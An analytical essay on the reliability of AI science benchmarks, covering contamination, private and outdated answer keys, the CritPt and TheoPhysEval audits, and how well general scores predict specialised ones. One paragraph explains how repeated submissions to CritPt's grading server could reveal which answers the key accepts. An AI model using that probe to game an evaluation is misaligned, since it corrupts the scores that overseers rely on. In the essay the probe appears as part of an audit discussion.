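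Some of the findings may also not be new. One question asks how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. According to the answer key, melatonin lowers the inflammatory factor NF-κB and raises a protective protein called SIRT1, among other effects. One model's answer included both. Yang and colleagues list it as a failure because the model gave textbook mechanisms instead of the paper's specific results. But if a model can produce part of the key from textbook knowledge, that part was already known.

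The claim is therefore too strong. Using recent papers greatly reduces the risk that a model has memorised a question and its answer, because neither existed before the team generated them, but the model may still have seen the finding. The team could measure the effect of this exposure by searching for an earlier version of every paper and comparing scores on questions from papers that have one with scores on the rest. The low scores suggest that leaks have not helped much so far, though even a small effect could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

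Unpublished results avoid most of these problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. No preprints of the results exist, so a model can't have trained on them, although the academics may have discussed their work elsewhere. But 21 results are too few to separate models of similar ability, and the test will lose its advantage as the academics publish.

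### Restricted access: the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and its collaborators introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. They keep its 322 questions private for safety as well as to prevent contamination, but share them with AI developers for testing. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

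Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have used the test when deciding how strong a new model's safeguards need to be, so an error in the answer key could affect those decisions as well as rankings. The quality of the key is especially important because experts score low on the test, which could mean either that the questions are hard or that specialists disagree about the answers. Outsiders can't check which without access to the questions.

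### When the right answer changes

A correct answer key can become wrong within a few years. For years, biologists regarded *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, whose cells grow to about three-quarters of a millimetre, as the largest known bacterium. In 2022 Jean-Marie Volland and colleagues described *Thiomargarita magnifica*, whose cells are typically about a centimetre long, in *Science*. The answer key to a 2020 exam question about the largest known bacterium would have become wrong two years later.

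This kind of error penalises a model whose training data includes the 2022 paper and rewards one that gives the old answer because it was trained on older text. Web access makes the problem worse, because a model can look up the current answer and be marked wrong for it. The question's writer can prevent this by including a date, but the question then tests what biologists believed in that year.

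The cervical cancer task in LifeSciBench could go out of date in the same way. Its rubric rewards a model for pointing out that enfortumab vedotin is not yet standard treatment. If doctors adopt the drug, the rubric will reward a false statement. Long rubrics contain many such details. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of criteria go out of date each year. A task with 25 criteria would then have a 22% chance of containing at least one outdated criterion after a year. At that rate, about 167 of the 750 tasks would be affected. Their scores would usually be off by only a few points, but someone would have to recheck all 19,020 criteria to find the faulty ones.

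The answers to LABBench2's database questions can go out of date even without a new discovery, because curators regularly correct and update the records. Its PCR tasks should last much longer, because software checks the answers against the rules of DNA base pairing, which don't change.

Monthly renewal removes old questions before most of them can go out of date, but some DBench-Bio answers may be wrong from the start. Each answer comes from a single new paper that other laboratories have had no time to replicate, and some of those findings will turn out to be wrong. Waiting for replication would make the answer key more reliable, but it would also give developers more time to train on the findings.

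Outdated answers are hardest to find in a private question set, because only the makers and the people they trust with it can notice that a new paper contradicts the answer key. The makers need specialists who follow each subfield closely enough to catch these contradictions.

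## Physics: small sets of unpublished research problems

A program can usually check the answer to a physics calculation, and new papers don't change that answer if the problem states all its assumptions. Physicists have therefore written small tests from hard, unpublished calculations in their own research. CritPt, from September 2025, keeps its answers private. TheoPhysEval, from October 2026, tested five models on unpublished problems and then released the problems. The best models now solve nearly all of TheoPhysEval and, according to an outside audit, most of CritPt.

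### How physicists built CritPt

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 "challenges", each about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. More than 50 physicists from 30 institutions wrote them. A challenge took over 40 hours of expert work on average, compared with two paid hours for a GPQA question. Most challenges went through at least three rounds of revision before other physicists checked the derivations.

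The writers had to make sure a web search would not turn up the answer. Some changed the conditions of a published result or applied a known method to a new system. Others asked for an intermediate step that a paper leaves out. The answers also had to be hard to guess, so the writers avoided quantities that tend to come out as 0, 1/2 or π and asked for long decimals or complicated formulas. When they needed a yes-or-no question, they asked several together and gave credit only if all the answers were right.

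Each challenge also comes with two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 190. A checkpoint might be a simplified version of the problem or one step of the derivation.

The one challenge published with its solution is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. The computer stores two qubits, or units of quantum information, in four physical ones so that many errors can be detected. The first checkpoint involves a circuit with two gates. Each gate fails with probability p, and 12 of the 15 equally likely kinds of failure damage the state. The fidelity, a measure of how close the result is to the intended state, is therefore (1 − 12p/15)², or 98.4% if p is 1%. The full challenge is to find the fidelity of a longer circuit when no error has been detected. The answer is nearly impossible to guess, because it is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients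 such as 253,952/50,625.

When it could not run code, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved the first two checkpoints in all five attempts but never the full challenge. With code, it solved the full challenge in four of five attempts.

The model first solves the problem freely, then copies its final answer into a short Python template. A program checks whether numbers fall within a tolerance set by the physicist and whether formulas are algebraically equal to the answer key. The other 70 answers are on a private server, which accepts only complete sets of answers, at most ten times a day per account, and returns only the overall accuracy.

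CritPt covers a wide range of physics thinly. Condensed matter has the most challenges, with 25, while fluid dynamics and biophysics have two each. The total score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model handles fluid dynamics.

### Scores on the original version

At release, GPT-5 scored 5.7% without tools, 10.6% when it could run code, and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Searching added only two points, which suggests that the answers were not online. No other model scored above 2%. On the checkpoints, GPT-5 without tools scored 15.3% when it had to rely on its own earlier answers and 20.0% when it was given the correct ones, so early mistakes explain only a small part of its failures. Zhu and colleagues thought the test might remain difficult for new models for a long time.

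Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% in an early independent run that The Decoder reported. By May 2026 the top score was 30.6%, for GPT-5.5 Pro, according to *physics-intern*, a Hugging Face page about a research agent. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%.

With 70 problems, a score of 35.7% has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, so the gain since May could be due to chance. The scores seemed to have levelled off at about a third, even though models kept improving on other science tests.

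### An audit without the answer key

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, offer a different explanation for the low scores. Their team, mostly physicists at Yale, reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges, matching each to a specialist. The reviewers didn't have the official answers, so they solved the problems themselves.

They found flaws in 21 challenges, repaired 19 and dropped two. One flawed challenge is to calculate the energy of a quantum magnet, but the problem statement doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use for the spins. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

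The table compares scores on the public leaderboard with scores on the 54 challenges that remained after the audit.

| Model | Tools in the Yale run | Leaderboard, 70 challenges (%) | Yale, 54 challenges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 32.3 | 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 17.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | No | 5.4 | 28.2 |

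Repairing the questions accounts for little of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% against the reviewers' solutions on the 56 challenges in their original wording. It must usually have interpreted incomplete questions correctly, or at least as the reviewer did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled without tools in either run, so tools can't be the whole explanation, even though the leaderboard runs don't use any and tools had more than doubled GPT-5's score at release. The choice of challenges can't explain the tripling either. Even if all of Gemini's correct leaderboard answers had been among the 54, it would have scored only 23% on those. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the official answers or the grading program. Ansari and colleagues also suspect the evaluation, but only someone with the answer key can tell which part is at fault.

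The Yale solutions may contain errors too, because only one reviewer handled each CritPt challenge. When pairs of reviewers in the same study judged 196 questions from four other physics tests, they disagreed on 29% of them about whether the question, the grader or the model was at fault. The CritPt reviewers could also use AI tools, which may have introduced bias, as it may have in the repair of Humanity's Last Exam.

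In a separate audit, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the score is close to Yale's best.

CritPt's makers have since released CritPt v2, a revised version with 70 challenges. Artificial Analysis lets models run code when it tests them on CritPt v2. The index described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses only a "hard subset" of the challenges, perhaps because the best models already solve the rest.

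### TheoPhysEval: 49 out of 50

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon, which ruled out most work in progress. Some contributors used calculations from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors altered a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied.

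One problem asks for the Page time of a particular black hole model, roughly the moment when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, and the solver has to adapt its equations to four and solve them numerically. An author of that paper needed about a day, and the team estimated that other experts would have needed several. Another problem describes a game in which two players hide in three holes and take turns bombing one. The solver has to find the best strategy for each player.

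The team asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of, but didn't reject a problem because a model could solve it. Without that filter, the scores are a fairer guide to how well models do this kind of calculation. But the team invited experts it knew, and checkable problems are easier to find in some fields than in others. Quantum field theory has seven of the 50 problems and particle physics has two.

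The team wanted to avoid using a language model as judge, so it changed questions that called for a formula into ones that called for a number. One contributor, for example, asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The team added specific values for the particle's mass and speed and the material's properties, and asked for the numerical rates. Two prompts turned out not to specify their conventions fully, so the answer key for those two accepts each convention the models used.

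Each model attempted the problems once with web access and once without, and could run code both times.

| Model | Correct with web access | Correct without | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | Flat-rate plan |

Astra cost $2.33 per problem. It missed only one problem, which shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and no other model solved that problem either. The team admits that the solution involves some play on the wording. Web access made little difference, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

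#### What 49 out of 50 means

For a score of 98%, the standard error formula gives a 95% interval from 94% to 102%, and the upper end is impossible. An exact calculation uses the probability of each possible score. If p is Astra's true success rate on problems like these, the chance of at least 49 correct answers is

p⁵⁰ + 50p⁴⁹(1 − p)

This equals 2.5% when p is about 0.894, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is about 0.9995, where the chance of 49 or fewer correct answers, 1 − p⁵⁰, is 2.5%. The interval runs from roughly 89% to 100%. Fifty problems are too few to tell whether Astra would fail on one such problem in ten or almost none.

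The test can't rank the top two models either. Astra solved three problems that Opus 5.5 missed with web access, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model by chance one time in four.

A better model than Astra could solve at most one more problem, so Astra had already saturated the test when the test was released. Keeping the problems unpublished guarded against leaks but couldn't prevent saturation. The test still separates weaker models, such as DeepSeek's and Google's smaller ones.

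Such calculations come late in a research project, after someone has chosen a question and turned it into a solvable problem. Ansari and colleagues also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) covers more of the research process by having agents review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and write a manuscript. At its highest setting, Astra costs an average of about $27 per task there, more than ten times its cost on TheoPhysEval.

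### Checking the key when models match its authors

Chandra's team first gave Astra a lower score because several more of its answers differed from the key. When the contributors rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every one of these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

The better a model is, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the answer key points to an error in the key. Suppose three of 50 keyed answers are wrong. A model that solves half of the other 47 problems disagrees with the key about 26 or 27 times, and the key is wrong in only three of those cases. A model that solves 98% of them disagrees about four times, and the key is wrong in three. Ansari and colleagues found this in practice. They reviewed 250 questions from four other physics tests on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and judged the model to be wrong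 on only 12.

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it. If Astra and a contributor made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the answer. Shared mistakes may be rare when an answer has many digits, but they are more likely here because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. A second physicist could test for them by solving a sample of the problems on which Astra and the answer key agreed.

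Expert-written mathematics problems can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its test.

### What private answers cost

The CritPt paper argues that fully public tests lose value over time because they are misused or their answers end up in training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) says its index is harder for developers to game because some data, including CritPt's solutions, are withheld, and it planned to withhold more.

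But secrecy has also made CritPt's errors much harder to find. Ansari and colleagues also reviewed CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory questions whose official answers are available. They could compare each official answer with their own, and they found flaws in 30 of the questions. For CritPt, they had to solve 56 research problems from scratch and still couldn't tell which official answers were wrong.

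An outsider could in principle use the grading server's totals to work out which of their answers were marked correct. They would submit a full set of answers, then resubmit it with one answer deliberately spoiled and see whether the total drops. Doing this for all 70 challenges takes 71 submissions, or eight days at ten a day. An auditor could find out this way which of their solutions disagree with the key, though not the answers in the key. A developer could test guesses the same way, and the daily limit would only slow them down.

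Published results also depend on a single answer key. Epoch AI takes its CritPt scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which relies on the benchmark makers' server. An error in the key therefore affects both sites, so they are not independent sources. Zhu and colleagues describe the server as a compromise that lets anyone test a model without seeing the answers.

Testing a commercial model also means sending the problems to its developer. TheoPhysEval's runs without web access still had to contact the companies' servers, so the companies received every problem. Even without the answer key, a developer whose model solves 49 of 50 problems has 49 correct solutions in its records. Testers can avoid this only by running downloadable models on their own computers. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out leaks, partly because of the contributors' own use of AI. One solution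 also appeared in print soon after the experiments.

The Yale audit has also made CritPt less secret. Ansari and colleagues offer their solutions to 54 of the original challenges for future testing and have put their data online, where developers may collect it as training text.

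## Does a general science score predict a specialised one?

A general science score can help someone choose a model for a narrow field only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as a good test of that field. Gu and colleagues checked this for 11 subjects, from organic chemistry to virology, and found that GPQA Diamond often ranked models quite differently from the specialised tests. They also built SciCustom, a system that assembles a test on any requested topic from existing questions, and its rankings were closer to those of the specialised tests. Larger studies, mostly outside science, find that benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Both findings can be right, because the similarity between rankings depends heavily on which models a study compares.

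### How SciCustom assembles a test

SciCustom takes its questions from 2,000,367 question-and-answer pairs in nine public collections, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. It sorts them by topic using ontologies, which are catalogues that link each scientific term to broader and narrower ones. A language model worked down through these catalogues, which cover 227 subdisciplines, and kept the terms about as broad as a textbook chapter title. Its instructions included "nuclear structure" as an example of the right breadth and "B-lymphocyte" as one that was too narrow. The result was 641 knowledge units.

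The team then trained a tagger, a small language model that labels each question with the units it involves. They used 50,000 artificial questions and 30,000 real ones for training. On 1,000 new artificial questions, the tagger scored 75–79% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong labels. It may do worse on real questions, which this test did not include.

When a user describes a topic, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each rank the knowledge units by relevance. The system keeps the ten units with the best average rank and lists every question that involves at least one of them. Questions that involve more of the ten come first, and ties go to questions whose units ranked higher.

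The system then has to decide how far down the list to go. Having models judge every question would be too expensive, so it uses a binary search. The three models vote on whether the question in the middle of the list is relevant. If most vote yes, the search moves to the middle of the second half, and if not, to the middle of the first half. Each vote halves the part of the list left to search, so a list of two million questions needs only about 21 votes.

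This works well if relevance declines steadily down the list, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't quite, so one stray question can move the cutoff a long way. For example, if the first question the models vote on is off-topic, the search drops the second half of the list. The team also tried taking the first 100 relevant questions from the top, but those tests agreed less well with the expert-written ones in all five health subjects. The team suspects that the top questions are textbook facts that most models saw in training, so nearly every model gets them right.

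More than 200,000 questions can remain after the search. The system picks 100 that resemble the full set in readability and difficulty. It estimates difficulty from how unlikely the reference answer is under a language model. A language model then adds wrong options to any question that isn't already multiple choice.

Three master's students who specialise in AI for chemistry checked 50 of the converted questions. On average, they rated 92% as correct but 70% as relevant to the requested topic. Gu and colleagues say these ratings confirm that the method is reliable. The ratings support that claim for correctness, but a test with 30% of its questions off-topic would partly measure general chemistry.

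### A test on pericyclic reactions

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the system on pericyclic reactions, for which they knew of no existing language-model test. In these reactions, electrons move around a ring of atoms as bonds break and form in a single step. The three-dimensional shape of the product can depend on whether heat or light drives the reaction, so a chemist has to reason about the symmetry of the electron orbitals. The Humanity's Last Exam question about a molecule with seven double bonds involves a pericyclic reaction, but one question isn't enough to rank models.

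For this request, the top-ranked units included "cyclization", "aromatic hydrocarbon" and "ring compound". The system collected questions with these tags and made them multiple-choice. A PhD researcher in AI and chemistry agreed that the top units were the most relevant.

However, the units are much broader than the request, so a question about naming a ring compound or the stability of benzene could have the right tags without involving a pericyclic reaction. It is also unclear whether the finished test ranks models correctly, because there was no expert-written test to compare it with. At GPQA's rate of two paid hours per question, experts could write 50 questions in about 100 hours, which would provide at least a rough check.

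### The experiment

The main experiment used subjects that already had expert-written tests. Gu and colleagues ranked ten models on six ChemBench subfields and on five health subjects from MMLU-Pro, and treated these rankings as correct. They then ranked the same models on GPQA Diamond, on SciCustom's tests and on several other benchmarks. The ten models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large.

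The table uses Spearman's correlation to show how closely three of the rankings matched the expert tests. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Subject | Questions in the expert test | GPQA Diamond | MedQA | SciCustom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 429 | 0.72 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| Analytical chemistry | 152 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 92 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
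| Physical chemistry | 165 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Materials science | 84 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Technical chemistry | 40 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Anatomy | 79 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.62 |
| Nutrition | 179 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Medical genetics | 54 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Human aging | 86 | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Virology | 46 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

SciCustom predicted model rankings on the expert test better than GPQA Diamond did in every subject, with an average correlation of 0.74 against 0.38 in chemistry and 0.57 against 0.07 in health. The same model came top on SciCustom and the expert test in eight of the 11 subjects, which matters most to someone who needs only one model. Kendall's rank correlation shows a similar pattern.

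GPQA Diamond tended to predict specialised scores better in subjects it covers more. Its predictions were best in organic chemistry, which makes up about a third of its questions, and poor in the health subjects, for which its only relevant questions are 19 in biology. Even a test limited to the right science could predict poorly. Scores on MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions had a correlation of only 0.21 with scores on ChemBench's organic section and −0.61 with scores on its materials section.

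### How much ten models can show

With only ten models, each correlation is very uncertain. A common way to estimate the uncertainty, Fisher's method, first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(m − 3) for m models. For GPQA Diamond and analytical chemistry, r is 0.61, so z is 0.709. With ten models the standard error is 0.378, and the 95% interval for z runs from −0.03 to 1.45. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.90. The 0.03 for technical chemistry has an interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so GPQA Diamond might rank models there fairly well or nearly backwards.

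A single correlation can be misleading. MedQA scores correlate at 0.72 with scores in technical chemistry, which covers running chemical processes on an industrial scale, while scores on MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions correlate at only 0.31. There is no obvious reason why a medical exam should be the better predictor, so chance is the most likely explanation.

SciCustom's lead in all 11 subjects is stronger evidence than any single correlation, but the 11 results are not independent because every comparison uses the same ten GPQA Diamond scores. An unusual score for one or two models could lower all of GPQA's correlations.

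The small size of the technical chemistry test can't fully explain GPQA Diamond's poor result there, because SciCustom had a correlation of 0.86 with the same 40 questions. That correlation is surprisingly high. Suppose that the models' true abilities in technical chemistry have a standard deviation of 6 points, that they score around 70%, and that half of the chance error is shared because they answer the same questions. Two tests of exactly the same ability, one with 40 questions and one with 100, would then have a correlation of only about 0.67. If the standard deviation were 12 points, the correlation would be about 0.89. So the ten models may differ widely in technical chemistry, SciCustom's high correlation may be due to chance, or its questions may resemble ChemBench's more closely than the team realised.

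#### Problems with the expert tests

The five health tests come from MMLU-Pro, another broad suite, so for these subjects the experiment doesn't compare GPQA with tests that specialists designed for their own field. SciCustom also has an advantage on these tests because its pool includes other MMLU-Pro questions. Gu and colleagues removed those that overlapped with the expert tests, but the remaining ones are probably similar to the test questions in style and level.

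In materials science, SciCustom's correlation was only 0.42, so the team ran the models on MatSci-NLP, a second expert-written test with 9,466 questions. Its correlation with ChemBench's materials questions was only 0.31. If two expert-written tests correlate this weakly, neither can be treated as the correct ranking, and GPQA Diamond's 0.21 doesn't show that it failed. Gu and colleagues think the two tests measure different things because the field is so broad. The small size of ChemBench's materials section probably also lowered the correlation.

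#### Reused questions

All nine collections in SciCustom's pool are public, so any of the ten models may have been trained on the questions. This is a real possibility for SciRIFF, SciInstruct and Mol-Instructions, which researchers made to train language models on scientific tasks. A model trained on them would have an advantage on a SciCustom test unrelated to its ability in the field.

ChemBench is public too. If the same developers trained their models on both ChemBench and SciCustom's sources, that would explain part of the agreement between the two rankings. Removing questions that appear in both tests doesn't prevent this. Testing the models on new, unpublished questions in one or two of the subjects would show whether SciCustom's rankings hold.

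The experiment is reasonable evidence that GPQA Diamond is unreliable for choosing between capable general-purpose models in a subfield. It is weaker evidence that SciCustom would do as well on a topic that has no expert test.

### The evidence for a common factor

Studies that compare many benchmarks usually find that a model that does well on one also does well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's score on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its mathematics score nearly as well as it predicts its score on another coding benchmark.

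This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It estimates one ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's index puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. But Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for chemistry or biology.

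Other researchers have measured how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. If it explained 100%, one number per model would reproduce that model's score on every test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023.

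| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release date | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | About 50% |

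Newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes benchmarks agree. Krakauer adjusted for this by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. One factor still explained 77% of the variation, so progress over time only partly explains the agreement. He also reports that the share fell to 64% among the newest models, and argues that models are becoming more specialised. But the 64% figure comes from only four models on four benchmarks, and random numbers would often give a similar result.

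#### Evidence from scientific subjects

Most of these benchmarks cover mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so they provide little direct evidence about subfields of chemistry. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence from 4,272 models and 56 MMLU subjects, many of them scientific. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. About 98% of the models were community-made variants of a few open models, and model sizes ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. Much of the correlation therefore comes from large models scoring higher than small ones in nearly every subject.

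*AstroMMBench* (2025) makes the most direct comparison between a general and a specialised score. Across 25 models that can interpret images, general and astronomy scores had a correlation of 0.82. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.92, so the relationship is strong. But the 34-billion-parameter Ovis2 did better in astronomy than GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which both had higher general scores.

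#### One ability or many?

In Epoch AI's analysis, GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in the common factor. A second, much weaker factor distinguished models that were good at using computers to complete tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This second factor was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding and computer use.

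Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but if the abilities are separate, a general score will be least reliable in fields that no developer has worked on. Industrial chemistry may be such a field, though a correlation based on ten models and 40 questions can't show that it is.

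### Why both findings can hold

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined agreement among more than 40 benchmarks. Two benchmarks often ranked a wide range of models similarly but disagreed about the best few. The team confirmed this by comparing random groups of models with groups of models ranked next to each other. The benchmarks agreed less on the adjacent groups, especially the small ones.

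A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's chemistry score is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated, chemistry-specific part. The correlation between general ability and the chemistry score is then

correlation = G / √(G² + C²)

where G is the standard deviation of general ability among the models and C is that of the chemistry-specific part. In a study that includes both weak and strong models, G might be 20 points and C 10, which gives a correlation of 0.89. Among models of similar strength, G might be only 4 points. The correlation then falls to 0.37, although the tests and the importance of chemistry-specific knowledge haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but the second result is very close to GPQA Diamond's average of 0.38 in chemistry.

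The range of models probably doesn't fully explain SciCustom's results. All ten models were general-purpose systems from major developers, but they differed in strength. GPT-4o is well over a year older than Claude Opus 4.5 and scored only 50% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests. ChemBench may also contribute, because it barely separates some models that are far apart on GPQA Diamond, so chance has more influence on their ranking.

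Perlitz and colleagues found that when only a few models are compared, the correlation between two benchmarks can vary greatly with the choice of models. They recommend using at least ten models from across the full range of ability, and also reporting how well the benchmarks agree on models of similar strength. Gu and colleagues had just enough models to meet that minimum, but reported only one correlation for the whole group.

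Scoring rules can also make two tests rank models differently. Berriche and colleagues found one dominant factor across their 23 tasks, yet two pairs of very similar tasks had Kendall correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24. The tasks in each pair came from different benchmarks, which differed in whether they gave partial credit and in how they treated alternative names for the same thing. When the team standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. A low correlation between a general and a specialised test therefore doesn't always mean that they measure different knowledge.

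### From exam questions to research problems

Two other projects compare scores on exam-style questions with scores on questions closer to research. They mainly report how far scores fall, which doesn't show whether the ranking of models changes, because a test can be much harder than GPQA Diamond and still rank models in the same order.

#### FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark in two parts, both covering physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-two former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the short-answer Olympiad questions. One Olympiad question gives clues about five unknown compounds, such as their molar masses and the reactions that connect them, and asks for their structures. Forty-five scientists wrote the Research questions, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours.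 Each Research question has a 10-point rubric, and a model passes if it gets at least 7 points. OpenAI published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research questions and withheld the rest to check for contamination.

GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. The 52-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the pass mark accounts for some of it, because a model that earns 6 points on every Research question scores zero. OpenAI also used its own models to filter questions by difficulty, which probably lowers those models' scores relative to other developers' models.

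The ranking also changed a little. GPT-5.2 did best on the Olympiad part, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but tied with the older GPT-5 on the Research part. With the Research part's 60 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the two GPT models.

Models have since improved on olympiad questions. In *ScienceArena*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89.5% of the points on real physics olympiad papers and 95.1% in biology. But a model that did well in one science didn't always do well in another. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash did surprisingly well on the US chemistry olympiad despite weaker results in physics.

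#### Scientific discovery evaluation

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDE, a benchmark of 1,125 questions based on research projects that interested the scientists involved. Experts broke these projects down into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction or finding the gene responsible for a trait, and then wrote or collected questions for them. SDE has 486 questions in materials science, 276 in chemistry, 200 in biology and 163 in physics.

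The best scores on SDE were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology and 60% in both chemistry and physics, while GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond. Song and colleagues conclude that success on general science questions doesn't carry over fully to research. The gap is real, but the two kinds of question partly overlap because some SDE questions came from existing benchmarks such as GPQA.

SDE also provides some evidence that a large lead on a general benchmark can disappear on a specialised one. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. On SDE's biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 71% and GPT-5 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Different reasoning settings may have contributed to the loss of GPT-5's lead.

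The differences between scenarios were much larger. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to simpler starting materials), but only 23% of those on finding a structure from an NMR spectrum. Those scenarios have 48 and 31 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 62 points. Other scenarios are too small for such comparisons. Song and colleagues count GPT-5 as significantly worse than the older o3 in eight scenarios, using a threshold of 7.5 percentage points, but in a scenario with 20 questions, a difference of two questions exceeds that threshold.

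The leading models from four developers mostly scored poorly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, any two models' scores across scenarios had a correlation above 0.8. The kind of task may therefore matter more to a chemist than which of these models they use. All four would probably have been more useful for suggesting a synthetic step than for interpreting an NMR spectrum.

#### From questions to whole projects

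Song and colleagues also tested models on eight research projects, in which a model proposes an idea, receives the result of a simulation or other check, and tries again. No model did best on all eight, and scores on the related questions did not consistently predict success on the projects.

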